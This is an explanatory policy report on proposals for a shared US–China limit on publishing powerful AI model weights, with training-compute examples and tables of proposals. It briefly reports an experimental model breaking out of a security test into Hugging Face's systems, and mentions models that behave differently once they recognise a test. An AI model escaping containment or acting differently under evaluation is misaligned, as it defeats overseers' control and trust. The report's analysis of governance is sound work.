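# Proposals for a shared US–China limit on releasing powerful AI model weights

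## Open weights and the idea of a shared release limit

A shared release limit would be an agreement between the United States and China to bar their developers from publishing the weights of AI models above an agreed level of capability. A company could still train a model above the limit, use it, and sell access to it. Researchers and policy experts have proposed versions of this limit, but as of early December 2026 neither government has adopted one.

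### What publishing the weights means

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output, and their final values mostly determine what the model can do. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the licence lets users download the model, modify it, train it further and run it on their own machines.

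An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined met the Open Source Initiative's requirement on training data. The difference hardly matters for a release limit, since the weights alone are enough to run or retrain a model.

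The strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). Because every request goes through those servers, the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous answers with a separate filter, ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are released. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

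No one can recall the file once it is published. A court or ministry might force a hosting site to delete its copy, but that would not remove the copies already on private drives. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that after users have altered the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor regulators can see where they went. Because a government can reverse a mistaken block a few months later but cannot undo a mistaken release, the proposals concern a limit that applies before publication rather than a penalty afterwards.

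Blocking a release also has drawbacks. According to AISI, open weights let users keep their data in-house, adapt the model to a narrow task, and build on something that no provider can change or switch off. Some safety research also needs the weights. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

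Some people in the industry doubt that publishing model weights adds much danger at present. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that the best Chinese models are now so large that most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. This argument holds better for someone with a laptop than for someone who can rent hardware. AISI ran models through a simulated break-in to a corporate network and estimated that one long attempt cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models used for comparison.

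### Mythos and Kimi K3

Two events made the question urgent in 2026. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

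Anthropic does not publish the weights of its main models, so Mythos was never a candidate for open release. The company withheld ordinary customer access to the model. It has since widened access gradually, which an open-weight developer could not do. In October, it opened a three-tier programme for security professionals who pass its checks.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model beat the leading American systems in a ranking of front-end coding (building websites and user interfaces). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the shock in Washington and Silicon Valley, where people had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

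The results on hacking were less dramatic. Four days before the weights came out, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the most cyber-capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

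So Kimi K3 led people to expect an open-weight equivalent of Mythos sooner, though it was not one itself. The wait was short. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that Z.ai's newest open model could, like Mythos Preview, build complete working attacks without human help.

### Who leads in open weights, and by how much they trail

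Chinese firms lead in open-weight models, both in strength and in use. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, put Chinese models' share of downloads from Hugging Face at 41 percent, even though China blocks the site. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Seven of the eight were Chinese. However, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back at least one of its strongest models.

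The gap between open and closed models is harder to determine because evaluators measure different things. Raschka (2026) gives the newest figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index. AISI's study and a later one by Barry for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only hacking. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks whose questions developers could not have seen.

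| Estimate | Date | Open model | Abilities covered | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 (93 days) |
| Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |

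The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions that are already public. If so, the private-benchmark figures are more accurate. The estimates also depend on the date. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days by 3 December. On that date the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts it about three months behind Kimi, the leading Chinese open model.

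All these estimates also count from the date a closed model reaches the public, or at least becomes known to the evaluator. A laboratory may have had the same ability in private for some time, so the full interval between a dangerous ability first appearing and its open release is probably longer than the table shows. Even so, the interval is short for diplomacy. If the two governments took a year to agree on a limit set at the level of today's best closed models, an open model would, at the present pace, have passed that limit before they signed.

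### Talks, parallel action and a mutual threshold

Writing on this subject tends to conflate several kinds of cooperation, including talks between governments (Track I) and talks between unofficial experts from each side, such as academics and former officials (Track II). Track II participants can compare test methods or draft a text quite freely because nothing they say binds anyone. For the same reason, a limit that Chinese and American scholars endorse together is not yet the position of either state.

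The other distinction concerns what a government has promised. A release threshold is a stated level above which developers may not publish a model's weights, or may do so only with permission. Two governments have a mutual threshold if both accept one, each on condition that the other keeps it. If each adopts a similar rule for its own reasons, that is parallel action. If one side dropped its rule, the other would be free to publish under a mutual threshold, but under parallel action its own rule would stand, at least until its reasons for it changed.

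In 2026, the US and Chinese governments have at most acted in parallel on risky AI. A US executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before deployment. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for software flaws. Neither measure depends on action by the other country, and neither sets a shared limit on releasing weights.

Parallel action is much easier to arrange, since nobody has to negotiate or inspect anything, but it is weak if only one side restrains itself. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, argues that limits on American developers would do little to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Stoica offers this as a reason to doubt restrictions in general, but supporters of a mutual threshold can accept his premise and conclude that the limit must cover China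 too. They then have to explain why it should cover only two countries, when firms elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, have also been publishing weights for years.

### The four parts of a mutual threshold

Any shared limit needs a threshold, a test for whether a model exceeds it, the authority to stop a release, and a reason for both countries to comply. The threshold has to be clear enough that US and Chinese officials would agree on whether a given model exceeds it. They could base it on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or a comparison with models already public.

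The test has to come before publication, and it has to measure what anyone who downloads the weights could do with the model. A score that is low only because the model refused to help is not useful, since users can remove the refusals.

Testing alone cannot stop a release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared while Moonshot still held the weights, but neither institute had any power over the company, which released them on the announced date. A shared limit would require someone in each country with the power to block a release.

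Developers need a reason to comply because withholding weights puts them at a disadvantage. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, has said that openness made the company famous and that Americans would not otherwise accept its service. A firm like Zhipu will want to know why it should wait while a rival releases its weights, and its government will ask the same about the rival's government.

Moonshot's conduct shows that one company can set a release limit and run a test on its own. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October the company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81.0 percent on an internal cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. But Moonshot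 ran the test itself, no outside body could have overruled its decision, and no American firm promised anything in return.

Suppose all four parts are in place and the two governments have set the limit at working attacks on a quarter of an agreed set of browser flaws. A Chinese company wants to publish the weights of a new model. It gives a copy to a national testing body, which retrains the model so that it no longer refuses, then tests it on 40 flaws. The model produces working attacks for 14 (35 percent). The ministry that controls releases refuses permission, though the company may still sell access through its own servers, and Beijing sends the result to Washington. An American company is ready to publish a model of about the same strength. US officials block that release too, because they have seen enough of the Chinese test to believe the result and because they expect Beijing to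 lift its ban the day the American weights are published.

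## What has been proposed, and by whom

Nobody has published a plan as complete as that example. Most writers on US–China AI relations want something looser, such as regular meetings where technical staff compare safety tests, and some would keep limits on open models out of those meetings. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further and has called for both countries to stop publishing powerful weights. His seems to be the only explicit proposal for a two-sided ban, and he has not said how powerful a model must be for the ban to apply.

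### Talks that bind nobody

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged the two governments to keep the dialogue modest. Specialists from the relevant agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions in exchange for the other's information.

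MacCarthy and Schonander regard making open models safer as an unsolved technical problem that the specialists could discuss. But they think American officials would be wrong to press China to restrict such models. Chinese companies publish nearly all their models, partly to embed them in computer systems at home and abroad, so Beijing would take the pressure as an attempt to hold its industry back. Washington also doesn't restrict open models itself, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them. That policy is a good reason not to demand restrictions from China alone, but it is a weaker objection to a mutual threshold, under which Washington would restrict its own developers too. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that the two sides might eventually discuss release restrictions, once they have built some trust.

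They propose parallel action, an approach they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who calls it "AI safety in parallel". As a precedent, they cite the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already intended to keep that control, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The same method could produce a joint statement on open weights, but only after each government had decided separately that it wanted a limit.

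According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan told a Brookings event in October that useful exchanges could cover how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that reliably contain a model. Neither would immediately require a binding restraint from the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. If he is right about the data, exchanges like those Sheehan suggested would have to come before a threshold anyway, since they are one way to gather it.

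Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, would start with testing as well. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would share the prompts it uses to draw out sensitive data, or any specialist knowledge, in biology for instance, that could add to the risk. A month earlier, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), he and Christina Knight made the more general argument that someone in any country could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid.

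Singer rules out easing US export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander do too, giving the example of trading chips for limits on Chinese open models. Ruling out such trades would remove the most obvious thing the United States could offer Beijing for those limits.

So far the two governments have followed this cautious advice. After Xi's visit to the United States in late September, China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November.

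### Shared standards and certificates

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper are unusual in starting from open weights. In The Wire China in June 2026, they proposed a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by each country's leading developers. If the group did well, its work could inform common standards for high-risk open-weight models. After that, the two governments might agree on "capability and risk red lines" for both open and closed models. A capability red line for open models would be very close to a mutual threshold, but Loke and Casper mention it only as a possible later step and do not say where the line would fall.

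Much of Loke and Casper's argument should appeal to supporters of open models. They argue that both governments regard these models as good for growth, but that a serious incident would probably turn the public in both countries against open models. Limiting the most dangerous releases would therefore protect all the others. They also warn that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

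In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy lists "responsible release practices" among the matters on which the two countries could converge, along with pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, and suggests a joint technical working group. Xiao does not say whether responsible release would ever mean withholding the weights. The article also suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable uses of AI in cyberspace, which would not restrict what companies publish. Xiao adds that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks, which has left Americans to shape much of it.

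The US and Chinese governments have both signed a text on open models. On 23 July 2026, in Chengdu, the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", as The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported. The phrase does not specify a level of capability above which weights should be withheld. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 four days after the APEC statement.

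In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), published the same day as the Brookings piece, MacCarthy, writing alone, asks for much more than he did with Schonander. He wants auditors to test every model before deployment for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would write the standards, and models that met them would receive a certificate. Open Chinese models would need one too, and the United States would enforce this through the sites that host them. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

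He is mainly concerned with trade. He sees each country moving towards a ban on the other's models, which would hurt the many American firms that build on Chinese ones (reportedly including Airbnb and DoorDash), and he proposes certification as a way to keep both markets open. The scheme would limit releases on sites under American control, but a Chinese company could still publish an uncertified model on a Chinese site. The American rule would apply whether or not China copied it, so the scheme is parallel action, with the hope that China follows. It is also hard to reconcile with MacCarthy's advice not to press China on open models, since a company that cannot get its model onto the main American sites will certainly feel pressed. However, he would begin with only an exchange of information and no expectation of an agreement.

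### Mutual constraints and red lines

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants the talks to produce agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him on this but disagree with him. The agreements would limit what each country can build, whether or not anyone publishes it.

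McGuire discussed open weights with Mallaby in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He agreed that the United States should make a serious effort to limit powerful open models, but warned that free-speech law and industry interests would make this difficult. He thinks the country needs its own law regardless of China. His first priority, though, is to keep China short of advanced chips. Because the best open models are Chinese, he thinks the surest way to limit them is to hold back Chinese AI.

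Chip controls can delay the development of a dangerous open model, but they do not stop anyone from publishing it. The delay also seems to be shrinking. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by China Daily, the gap in benchmark scores between top Chinese and American models fell from about 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. McGuire expects the controls to have more effect as training takes more computing power. He may be right, but there is no sign of this in the figures yet.

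The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis-management mechanism through which the two governments would draw red lines around hacking with AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander also consider this too ambitious for now. The red lines mostly concern conduct, and open weights matter most to the one on third-party use.

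Around the start of September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV posted what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, built on that phrase. It proposed that the two governments define such a threat together, narrowly at first, as the point at which they would have to slow the development of frontier models. It also proposed an emergency line, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

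This plan is mainly motivated by the worry that humans might lose control of AI, so its definition would apply to development. It could also apply to releases, since a model dangerous enough to make its developer slow down is presumably too dangerous to publish. The think tank also wants the working group to explore what the Chinese side means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

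CCTV's other condition is that Washington should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met this condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. That reading is generous, since both are state measures, the audits are more than a year away, and the federal testing framework was still secret when the think tank wrote.

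A few writers want a treaty. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that Jeremie Harris, a policy analyst known as a China hawk, said in July that a treaty would probably have to be "on the table" to give both countries time to vet models before releasing them. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi forbid the development of unsafe AI, with the ban taking effect only when models come close to causing global threats. A 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would instead cap the computing power used in training. Bans on development would restrict much more than a release threshold would.

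### Mallaby's two-sided ban

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported chip controls on China in 2023 but has since come to doubt them. In 2026 he spent eight days in China promoting his book about the AI laboratory DeepMind. In about thirty conversations on AI there, he was surprised that people brought up safety without his asking. He admits this is thin evidence, and the book's translator told him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration.

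He argues from the Cold War, when he says there were two separate nuclear dangers. Deterrence kept the superpowers from attacking each other, while a non-proliferation regime kept the bomb from terrorists and other states. He argues that American AI policy deals only with the rivalry with China. He says Chinese laboratories will soon match Mythos and, judging by their record, will publish the weights, making them available to any criminal group. Since an American ban alone would not prevent that, he told McGuire that the two countries must "both agree that open source is a bad idea".

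Mallaby explained how this might work in a May interview with The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Each government would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and the shared rules would include not publishing weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI independently. They would still get access to closed models, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed countries without nuclear weapons to have civilian nuclear power. He would consider loosening the chip controls to win China's agreement, but would not give them up beforehand.

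The Wire China's interviewer asked Mallaby why talks were necessary if China was going to restrict its strongest models for its own reasons. Mallaby answered that China might keep a Mythos-type model from its own public and still let the weights go abroad, where the damage would fall on Western networks. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial US–China talks makes the related point that terrorists and criminals would get their models from whichever country had the looser controls. This is probably the best reason to want a shared threshold rather than separate restrictions in each country.

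Mallaby does not specify how capable a model must be for the limit to apply. He refers to "powerful" open models and, most often, to Mythos. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, recorded on 24 June, he imagined that DeepSeek might be ready to publish a model of that class in a year, and that the alarm might push Washington and Beijing into a joint restriction on open weights, a subject he called "taboo" until then. It took only about three months for an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to match Mythos in building attacks, and no joint restriction followed. A ban at the level of Mythos would now come too late to keep that ability out of public hands, though it could still stop the release of stronger models.

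The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least binding to the most.

| Proposal | Date | What the two governments would do | Limit on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | July 2026 | Compare tests and safeguards | None |
| Xiao | September 2026 | Seek common ground on testing and release practices | None stated |
| Loke and Casper | June 2026 | Form a working group, then write shared standards | Possible red lines later |
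| MacCarthy | July 2026 | Require certificates for all models, open ones included | Only on sites under US control |
| Triolo | By July 2026 | Draw red lines around dangerous uses | None stated |
| Center for American Progress | September 2026 | Define the threat that would require slower development | None stated |
| McGuire | By July 2026 | Accept some constraints on AI development | None in the talks; wants a US law |
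| Mallaby | 2026 | Review models before release | Ban on powerful open models, level unstated |

### Unofficial talks and company promises

Track II participants have discussed related subjects for years. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists topics that experts from the two countries could discuss without giving away secrets. They include red lines for developing and deploying AI, ways to keep dangerous systems from spreading to third countries, and norms about what researchers publish. Guest and Williams thought publication norms were fairly safe to discuss because doing so is unlikely to help anyone get around them. Open weights appear only in a footnote, which lists "no unsafe open-sourcing" among several practices that could slow the spread of dangerous AI. Those practices come from a 2023 survey that seems to have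 reached only experts at Western institutions, so it doesn't show what Chinese experts think.

Guest and Williams point to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where experts from China, the United States and other countries had already named red lines that nobody should cross in developing or deploying advanced AI. They suggest that further meetings could add to these red lines or work out what complying with them would involve. How the red lines apply to open weights would depend largely on whether publishing a model counts as deploying it.

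Brookings and Tsinghua have run a separate Track II dialogue since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants, Chan proposes common guidelines for deployed models, including limits on their answers about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. Attackers could then no longer turn to whichever country had the laxer models. But users can often remove such limits from an open model. Another participant, Qi Haotian, supports cooperation in small steps but does not want it to rest on "broad limitations on capability diffusion". In the talks that Geopolitechs describes, some Americans suggested that both countries build a shut-off switch into frontier systems. A user might well be able to remove the switch from an open model.

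Companies on both sides have made promises of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed safety commitments, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to do so. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic version. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found similar promises, sometimes in identical words. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

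The two texts differ on the points that matter most for a release limit. The companies in Seoul agreed to set red lines and to plan what they would do on reaching them. The Chinese text includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects but emphasizes red lines less. Singer suggests this may be because Beijing did not want to appear to overregulate AI. A company-level release threshold would need both red lines and safety measures for open-source projects. The Chinese commitments may matter more than their voluntary form implies, because an industry alliance under a government ministry led the effort, and that alliance's earlier recommendations contributed to regulation.

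### Chinese proposals for domestic limits

Chinese legal scholars have described release limits in more detail than most of the people proposing a deal, although they are writing about China's own rules. In May 2026, at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, which Cheung and Wang set out:

- For basic, general-purpose open-source technology, a filing with regulators would be enough.
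- Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only in a limited way under strict control.

By late July, a commentary account run by CCTV was explaining this kind of scheme to the general public.

Huang Li makes a blunter proposal, that the government keep a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover very many models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would surely meet it, and a modest coding model that can spot a few common bugs might too. Like Mallaby, Huang would need to specify how capable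 a model must be before its release is restricted.

Either scheme could become China's side of a mutual threshold. But neither depends on what the United States does, and Chen's top tier protects China's national security in particular. Regulators applying it might block a model that threatened Chinese networks but allow one that mainly endangered other countries. Proposals for the American side are less developed. McGuire wants a law on open models but concedes that Americans do not yet have good answers about how to control them.

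### The case against signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed talks with China but opposed any formal agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the May summit, cites two treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, and the signatories designed their fleets around it. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the others had spent years planning for limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that when cheating is easy and hard to detect, an agreement restrains only the side that complies.

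Mallaby answers such distrust by arguing that the United States has dealt with worse partners. He cites Nikita Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba during the period when the two superpowers built the non-proliferation regime. The example is a little loose, since Khrushchev lost power four years before the 1968 treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union did sign the treaty while deeply distrusting each other.

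R Street's examples also fit limits on development better than limits on release. Under a release threshold, both countries could keep building the strongest models they can, so a country that quit the agreement would not gain the kind of head start Japan did. Its rival could publish its own models within days. Secret cheating would also be harder, because people must be able to find published weights to use them, and Loke and Casper think this makes open models unusually easy to check. But a government could still let a model leak and call it theft, and retaliation for a breach would not get the weights back.

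The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (August 2026) attacks Mallaby's idea. It argues that most American allies gave up nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan. It also argues that a ban would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites. That attack shows that a ban would be too late for some tools, but not that releasing much stronger ones would make no difference.

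A more basic difficulty is deciding what to measure. According to Mallaby, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School objected that everyone can recognise a nuclear weapon, whereas harmful and harmless uses of AI are much harder to separate in a treaty. R Street Institute similarly argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. These objections apply to a release limit as much as to any other limit on AI.

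## Limits set by training compute or model size

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the closest AI equivalent to the ship tonnage limited by naval treaties. A developer can calculate it before training ends, without testing whether the model can help build a weapon. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Model size is even simpler to measure, since anyone who has the model file can count its parameters.

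Arms-control treaties have often used numerical limits like these. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that cap as a precedent for limiting training compute, because two governments have less room to disagree about the meaning of a number than of a phrase.

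### Counting the operations

A standard approximation for a language model's training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

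N counts only active parameters because many large models use only a small part of the network to process each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek said it trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' figure for V3 is 3 × 10^24.

Now imagine a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same total as Kimi K3. Suppose that 50 billion are active for each token and that the developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Then:

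C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer could publish this model under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because training it used 9 percent of that amount. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would block its release, since training used nine times that much compute, and so would a limit of 2 trillion parameters.

The effect of a compute limit depends on how the rule counts parameters as well as on the threshold. If officials mistakenly put all 2.8 trillion parameters into the formula, instead of only those active for each token, they would get 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would fail even the 10^26 limit. A 2-trillion-parameter size limit would allow a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, all active for every token, even though training it on the same data would take 38 times as much compute as training the 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

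Training compute is also harder to verify than to calculate. An official in the other country could count the parameters in a set of weights, but would need the developer's records to learn how many tokens were used to train them. Companies do not always disclose or even track their exact training compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

### A draft treaty with very low limits

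Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

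The two training-compute thresholds were chosen partly by what a small group could do unnoticed. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a small hidden cluster would take a long time to cross the upper one.

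The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP was already below the training compute of leading open models in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They also expected better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement took effect.

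They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a good reason to base a training limit on compute, but a much weaker reason to base a release limit on it, because evaluators can test a trained model before it is released.

None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with publishing weights. The agreement would prevent the imagined model above from being trained at all, but it would let developers publish any model they had trained lawfully. It would also leave existing open models in circulation, because Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using them. It would only ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further. That would prevent a major upgrade but probably not the removal of safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning (further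 training for a particular purpose) at typically less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which for R1 would be under 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Weights that developers have already released can undermine a limit on training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a follow-up by one of the draft's authors, explains that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible. Supporters of a training treaty therefore have a reason to want a release limit first.

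### The 10^26 figure in American policy

The best-known compute threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more compute than that and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not stop them from training such a model or publishing its weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

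A week earlier, the Commerce Department had used the same number in its "diffusion rule" on exports of AI chips and models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the rule created a new export-control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not cover weights that were freely available to the public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

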